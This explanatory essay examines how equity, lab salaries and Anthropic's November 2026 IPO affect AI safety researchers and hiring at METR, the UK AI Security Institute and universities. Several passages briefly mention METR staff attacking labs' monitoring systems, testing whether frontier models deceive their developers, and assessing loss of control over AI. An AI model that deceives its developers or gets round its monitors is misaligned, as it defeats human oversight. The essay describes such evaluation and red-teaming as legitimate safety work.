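No published count of safety researchers' moves separates those prompted by better offers from those prompted by disagreements or reorganizations. Zeki's figures combine all research and engineering staff, and SignalFire's cover recruits of every kind. The claim that Meta's money depleted safety teams is therefore unproven. Testing it properly would require comparing how often safety researchers left before and after June 2025, where they went, and whether they kept working on safety. The known cases point mostly to disagreement, and the largest group of them came a year too early for Meta to be the cause.

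### How shares change the cost of leaving

Suppose a safety researcher receives shares worth $4 million that vest equally over four years, and considers resigning after two. The researcher would keep half the shares and lose the other half. Each half would be worth $2 million at the original price, or $10 million if the price had risen fivefold.

The rise in share price makes resigning five times as expensive. But someone who can sell $10 million of shares can also afford to stop working, and may care much less about the second $10 million. Which effect is stronger depends on the person and on whether the shares can be sold. Private companies largely control whether employees can sell, so a researcher may hold valuable shares and still need the salary.

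Some researchers also expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, according to Axios. Anyone who believes this has a reason to earn as much as possible now and to delay a resignation they might otherwise think they could afford.

Researchers who own shares also have a financial interest in how quickly their company releases products. If a researcher with $10 million in shares reports a problem that delays a new model, and the delay lowers the share price by 2 percent, the researcher loses $200,000. Most researchers would probably still report a clear danger. The money is more likely to matter when the evidence is ambiguous and someone has to decide whether another month of testing is worthwhile.

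A serious accident would hurt the share price, so shares also give staff a reason to be careful. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and the harm to everyone else could be far greater. Kokotajlo thought incentives shaped opinion inside the labs more generally. He told Goldman it was unsurprising that companies decided winning the race was good for humanity, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized."

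Kokotajlo's resignation showed how an employer could use equity to discourage criticism. In 2024, OpenAI's exit terms required departing staff to promise not to disparage the company or risk losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity at stake made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After Vox published the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise. Departing staff still lost their unvested shares, as is usual.

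Coxon also gave up equity. He told Axios (*Scoop*, September 2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he criticized just as publicly. His case shows that unvested shares do not always keep people from leaving, although after three years at two frontier labs he could presumably better afford the loss than most people.

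### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. The price closed at $88.91 on November 20, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). When the company first filed in June, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that a listing could allow employees to sell shares they had earned. Companies normally restrict such sales for some months after a listing, so it is probably too early to tell whether the money will lead more people to resign or speak out.

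In August, Axios cited one unnamed source who said Amodei was already concerned that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission. Fore's retelling turned this into a concern about keeping committed employees. That is a different problem, because Anthropic could recruit people who cared about the mission and still lose them once they were rich.

Anthropic tries to screen for motive. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in late August, described a culture interview that every candidate has to pass. One applicant recalled being asked about a hypothetical in which Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about trading revenue for safety, and a former employee said interviewers worked from suggestions rather than a fixed script. On the anonymous workplace site Blind, one person claimed to have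 answered that they would be unhappy, and thought the interviewer disliked the reply.

The question probably won't filter out many people who want the money, because anyone who reads about it can work out the preferred answer, and some applicants already pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. It may still deter a few candidates, and new staff learn from it that the company might sacrifice their shares.

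The listing also gave employees a formal but limited vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes a Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. Holders can vote only on "certain limited matters" and have no right to profits. The seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder questions through a single Class F share. Each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each co-founder's ordinary shares are worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although all seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

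The Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If so, and the trust wanted to slow the company down for safety at the expense of its share price, employees could protect that decision by refusing to join founders who objected. But many of those employees would own ordinary shares that stood to lose value.

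### Dissent from people who stayed

In July 2026, more than a thousand people at AI companies, many of them presumably shareholders, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the count on July 28. The letter's website later listed 1,171 signatories, and by September *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) put the total above 1,300.

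The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Mark Chen, and Yue, Song and Zhao at Meta. Owning shares did not stop them from saying publicly that the industry might need to slow down.

However, signing was a fairly low-risk form of dissent, because the employees' own executives had also signed the statement. The signatories did not ask any lab to stop by itself, and a slowdown that applied to every company would not give any competitor an advantage. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

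After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Both men wrote this about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. They kept their jobs at the time, so a count of resignations would miss their dissent.

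## Can nonprofits, governments and universities still hire the people they need?

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, struggles to hire. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that she would like a team many times larger. She said METR could raise the money but was limited by the supply of qualified people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff at the time, only about five more than in mid-2025, when it put its size at about 30 in a job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*.

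The shortage already restricts METR's work. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said it limited the questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally. METR acknowledged in another job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, that it could not yet run evaluations quickly and reliably enough for regulators to build rules around them.

METR has also begun placing staff inside frontier labs to investigate incidents and attack the labs' monitoring systems. Each exercise can last several weeks and is likely to need two to five people, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. Working in four labs at once would therefore take eight to twenty people, and METR's website lists 25 technical staff.

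### What METR pays

METR pays far more than most nonprofits. In 2026 it advertised its main research post at a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 (METR, *Member of Technical Staff*). A cyberforensics post advertised later that year pays $402,048 to $578,583.

These salaries have risen quickly. In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000, and an older METR advertisement listed $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers. The bottom of the scientists' range has since risen by about 81 percent and the top by 38 percent, though the comparison is rough because METR has merged its researcher roles.

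Barnes's distinction between people and money is therefore not absolute. An employer with spare funds and empty posts can offer more, and METR has done so. It wrote in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it would consider "much higher" pay for exceptional researchers. Her statement is best read as saying that there are few good candidates at the salaries METR is willing to pay. She has a reason to publicize the shortage, since that may bring in applicants, but METR's slow growth supports her claim.

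### Comparing METR with the labs

Meta's reported maximum of $300 million over four years averages $75 million a year. That is about 149 times the top salary METR advertises for its main research post, $503,116, and about 130 times the top of the cyberforensics range. One year of it would pay all 35 of METR's staff that top research salary for more than four years.

The ratio makes METR's position look worse than it is. Meta was bidding mainly for capabilities researchers, and its figure includes shares, while METR's is a base salary.

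A safety researcher choosing between METR and a lab faces a much smaller salary gap. OpenAI's head of preparedness job paid $555,000, about 10 percent more than the top of METR's main salary range and slightly less than the top of METR's cyberforensics range. Anthropic's base pay for staff software engineers falls within METR's main range. METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" in *Careers*, and these figures support the claim.

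METR has no shares to offer. Suppose a lab and METR each offer a researcher a salary of $500,000 a year, and the lab adds shares worth $4 million over four years. The researcher would earn $1.5 million a year at the lab, three times as much as at METR. If the shares rose fivefold in value, the lab's package would be worth $5.5 million a year, or eleven times as much.

METR could try to make up the difference in cash. Giving each of its 25 technical staff an extra $1 million a year would triple their pay and cost $25 million a year. Staff would still not have the chance of a fivefold gain, and donors might reasonably ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

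The Next Web (2026) pointed out in June that even Google, already worth $2 trillion, could not easily match the appeal of shares in a company about to go public. Anthropic went public in November, so it can no longer offer new recruits that attraction, although they still receive shares.

### People who joined anyway

Some researchers have left the labs for METR. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join it. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that the public would not support slowing AI down while nobody outside the companies could see what they were building. He wanted to show "that independent checks are possible."

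Josh Engels left Google DeepMind at about the same time. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that both men were moving into independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems. METR now lists Engels among its technical staff, along with Tom Cunningham, the economic researcher who left OpenAI in 2025.

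So a nonprofit that cannot offer shares can still hire from the richest labs, at least when the recruit has become worried about what those labs are doing. But a few cases do not show how many other people METR tried and failed to hire. People who have already sold lab shares may find it easier to accept a job that offers none, and if so, the labs' high pay made METR's hiring slightly easier.

METR's other well-known hires include Ryan Greenblatt, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra, from the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Their moves strengthened METR without adding anyone to the field, as did Benton's, since he was already doing safety work at Anthropic. Whether the public gains from a move like his depends on how much more an independent researcher can achieve than one at a lab, and on who replaces him there.

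Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that more lab staff might join if governments set clear rules for outside testing. This is plausible because a researcher may hesitate to give up shares for an organization whose access depends on the labs' goodwill, and a legal mandate would make the job more influential and secure.

### Government pay

The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, has a special pay scale for technical staff. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its 2026 advertisement for a *Research Engineer*. Pay consists of a civil service base salary and a "technical allowance". At the highest level in its 2025 advertisement for a *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, the allowance was £76,230, more than half of the total, and the base salary was £68,770.

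The totals at the lower levels did not change between those two advertisements. At Level 3 the base salary rose from £35,720 to £39,850, but the allowance fell by the same amount, so the package remained £65,000 to £75,000. The higher base did add about £1,200 a year to recruits' pensions, because the employer contributes 28.97 percent of base salary.

| Post | Advertised yearly pay | Shares |
|---|---|---|
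| OpenAI, head of preparedness (December 2025) | $555,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, staff software engineer (August 2026) | $320,000–$405,000 | Yes |
| METR, cyberforensics (2026) | $402,048–$578,583 | None |
| METR, main research post (2026) | $285,548–$503,116 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff (2026) | £65,000–£145,000, including allowance | None |

The AI Security Institute's highest usual offer is well below METR's lowest at any recent exchange rate. But London salaries are generally lower than Californian ones, and the institute pays well by the standards of British public research. In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year research post at £45,505 to £51,465. A junior recruit at the AI Security Institute earns at least £13,500 more.

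Security vetting can limit government hiring regardless of salary. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but some posts require vetting. The lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher moving from San Francisco would not normally qualify for those posts on arrival.

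The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000, so CAISI would need a special exemption to match even the bottom of METR's main range. The EU AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, has hired many of its specialists on fixed-term contracts at standard EU grades.

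Governments can also pay outsiders for expertise they cannot hire. METR has a contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems, and the UK institute helps fund it. This gets around civil service pay limits but makes several public bodies dependent on the same 35 people at METR.

### What public bodies offer instead

An outside tester can see models from several competing companies, which a lab employee normally cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute works with frontier developers and other governments, and its job listing *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. A researcher there can take a finding to policymakers without going through a company's management.

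A public body may also give someone more responsibility than a lab would. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK institute, argued in July 2026 that filling a unique senior post outside the labs can matter more than adding one more senior hire inside them. A twenty-first senior safety researcher at a lab may do useful work without changing what the lab can do, while a research program at the institute may not exist unless someone is hired to lead it.

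Irving's argument is convincing for posts that would otherwise stay empty or go to a much weaker candidate. It is less convincing for junior staff, who might learn more in a lab with better computers and more experienced colleagues. It also depends on the institute being able to act on what its senior people find. The institute was still appealing for recruits in September 2026, so it had evidently not persuaded enough people to fill all its posts.

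### Whether universities should compete on pay

Universities were losing AI researchers well before Meta's campaign. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), an essay in Nature, cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This suggests that companies were taking the people universities would most want to keep. Because the two groups differ in both experience and citations, the figure does not apply to young researchers in general.

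Sanders, a data scientist, and Schneier, a security expert, think universities should refuse to join the bidding. They argue that important science comes from teams, and that anyone who pays a fortune for one person misunderstands how discoveries happen. They cite examples such as the detection of gravitational waves, and a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 that found papers by larger teams had more impact. They want universities to raise pay for graduate students and junior researchers, limit pay growth for prominent professors, and attract people by offering intellectual freedom and the chance to do public service.

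The evidence about teams supports spreading money across several hires less strongly than it seems to. Large teams may produce better papers and still depend heavily on a few members. Meta was also building a team, and several of the people it hired had already worked together on OpenAI's reasoning models. But a university still has reason to spread its money even if exceptional individuals matter, because hiring one star would leave less for everybody else, and it could never outbid Meta anyway.

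Sanders and Schneier also cite research showing that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 percent lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. This gives universities an advantage, particularly as DeepMind has tightened its publishing rules, but it covers only a small part of the pay gap. Someone earning $1.5 million at a lab might accept $1.2 million for the freedom to publish, but few universities could pay a professor that much.

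In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas make a different case for staying out. Both have watched colleagues leave for the labs. They worry about a "Silicon Tower", in which a few companies hold the knowledge of the most advanced AI and society loses the expertise to govern what they build.

Chandar and Frazier's own evidence shows the disadvantages of staying out of the labs. Lab researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can use, and the two cite OpenAI's finding that its median researcher gets 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human labor. An academic who declines a lab job keeps their independence but loses access to the models they want to study, and probably works more slowly as well.

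Computing power is just as hard to replace. Sanders and Schneier report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. They offer the Swiss model Apertus as an alternative. Public institutions built it with open data and a published development process, for use in industry and public administration.

Apertus is an example of work that universities can do without matching the labs. Academics can also study AI's effects on jobs, design laws, develop theory and run experiments on open models. But to check whether an unreleased frontier model deceives its developers, they need access to the model, which a higher salary would not provide.

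Sanders and Schneier are probably right that universities should not join the bidding, but their strategy does not solve the problem of access. A government could pay for shared computing, and labs could let academics examine models before release. Chandar and Frazier make a stronger case for some experts to stay outside the labs than for all of them to do so, because people inside also influence how safely the companies build.

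### When lab wealth pays for outside work

The shares that attract people to the labs may also fund work outside them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated in March 2026 that the Anthropic co-founders' pledges to donate 80 percent of their wealth were worth about $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion in total. That was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, had ever donated. At Anthropic's public offering price, the pledges would be worth about $112 billion, based on the co-founders' ordinary shares.

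Other employees have money to give too. In February 2026 Anthropic opened a tender offer for up to $6 billion of shares held by current and former staff. Buyers reportedly struggled to find enough sellers, so employees, let alone charities, may have received much less.

Much of the money will go to other causes, such as global health, and some may never arrive because the charitable pledges that many of Anthropic's staff have signed are not legally binding. Transformer also quoted David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, who said that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's staff to follow through eventually.

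Accepting donations from Anthropic's staff could weaken the organizations that are supposed to examine the labs. An evaluator that depends on those donations has a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic, even if nobody asks it to. Donors may also prefer groups that share their views. Transformer wrote that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, was unlikely to receive much, while groups whose evaluations support Anthropic's safety policy could do well. The safety field might grow but have fewer harsh critics.

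Nonprofits have chosen different rules on accepting money from AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from lab employees when Transformer wrote about them. METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with on major risk decisions. According to its website, METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, a frontier company's employees.

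METR therefore gives up a large source of funds, but Barnes says it can afford to. It may still benefit indirectly, because other donors can give more to METR if Anthropic's staff fund other nonprofits. It is less clear what happens when lab employees give to a pooled fund that makes its own grants. Longview Philanthropy runs such funds that support METR, and Transformer expected Longview to receive money from Anthropic's staff.

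METR refuses donations from the companies it evaluates, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them and needs their permission to examine unreleased models. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges objected that METR had too few staff to check Anthropic, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that METR had close social ties to the people it would be assessing. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of them.

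An evaluator with access can still find and publish things that outsiders would miss, so Gyges goes too far in treating these weaknesses as proof that the arrangement is useless. But the criticism about authority is hard to answer without legislation. Hiring from the labs also strengthens the social ties, because the people best able to understand Anthropic's systems are often its former employees.

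### Why money does not quickly produce experienced researchers

A nonprofit's budget can grow much faster than candidates can gain experience. METR (2026) advertised for an engineer with at least eight years of professional work with cloud infrastructure. For its cyberforensics post, it wants people who have investigated severe security incidents from start to finish and who also understand how companies train frontier models. Very few people can have both qualifications, because incidents involving advanced AI agents are so recent.

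Training newcomers takes up the time of experienced researchers, who are already scarce. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, each able to supervise two newcomers at a time, and a newcomer needs three years of training to work independently. The field can then produce at most 200 new independent researchers in three years, whatever its budget. If labs hire 40 of the senior researchers and they stop teaching outsiders, the limit for everyone else falls to 120.

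Until those newcomers are ready, extra money mostly helps employers outbid each other for the same people. It can still persuade some capable engineers to switch from other fields, and it can fund fellowships that increase the later supply. Hiring them still takes time. At METR, for example, candidates may have to complete take-home tests, technical interviews and a work trial of about two days, and staff have to assess them.

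AI systems may eventually make up for some of the shortage. METR already wants its investigators to build AI tools that sort through incidents involving tens of thousands of actions, too many for a person to read. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is a large part of what METR needs its senior researchers for.
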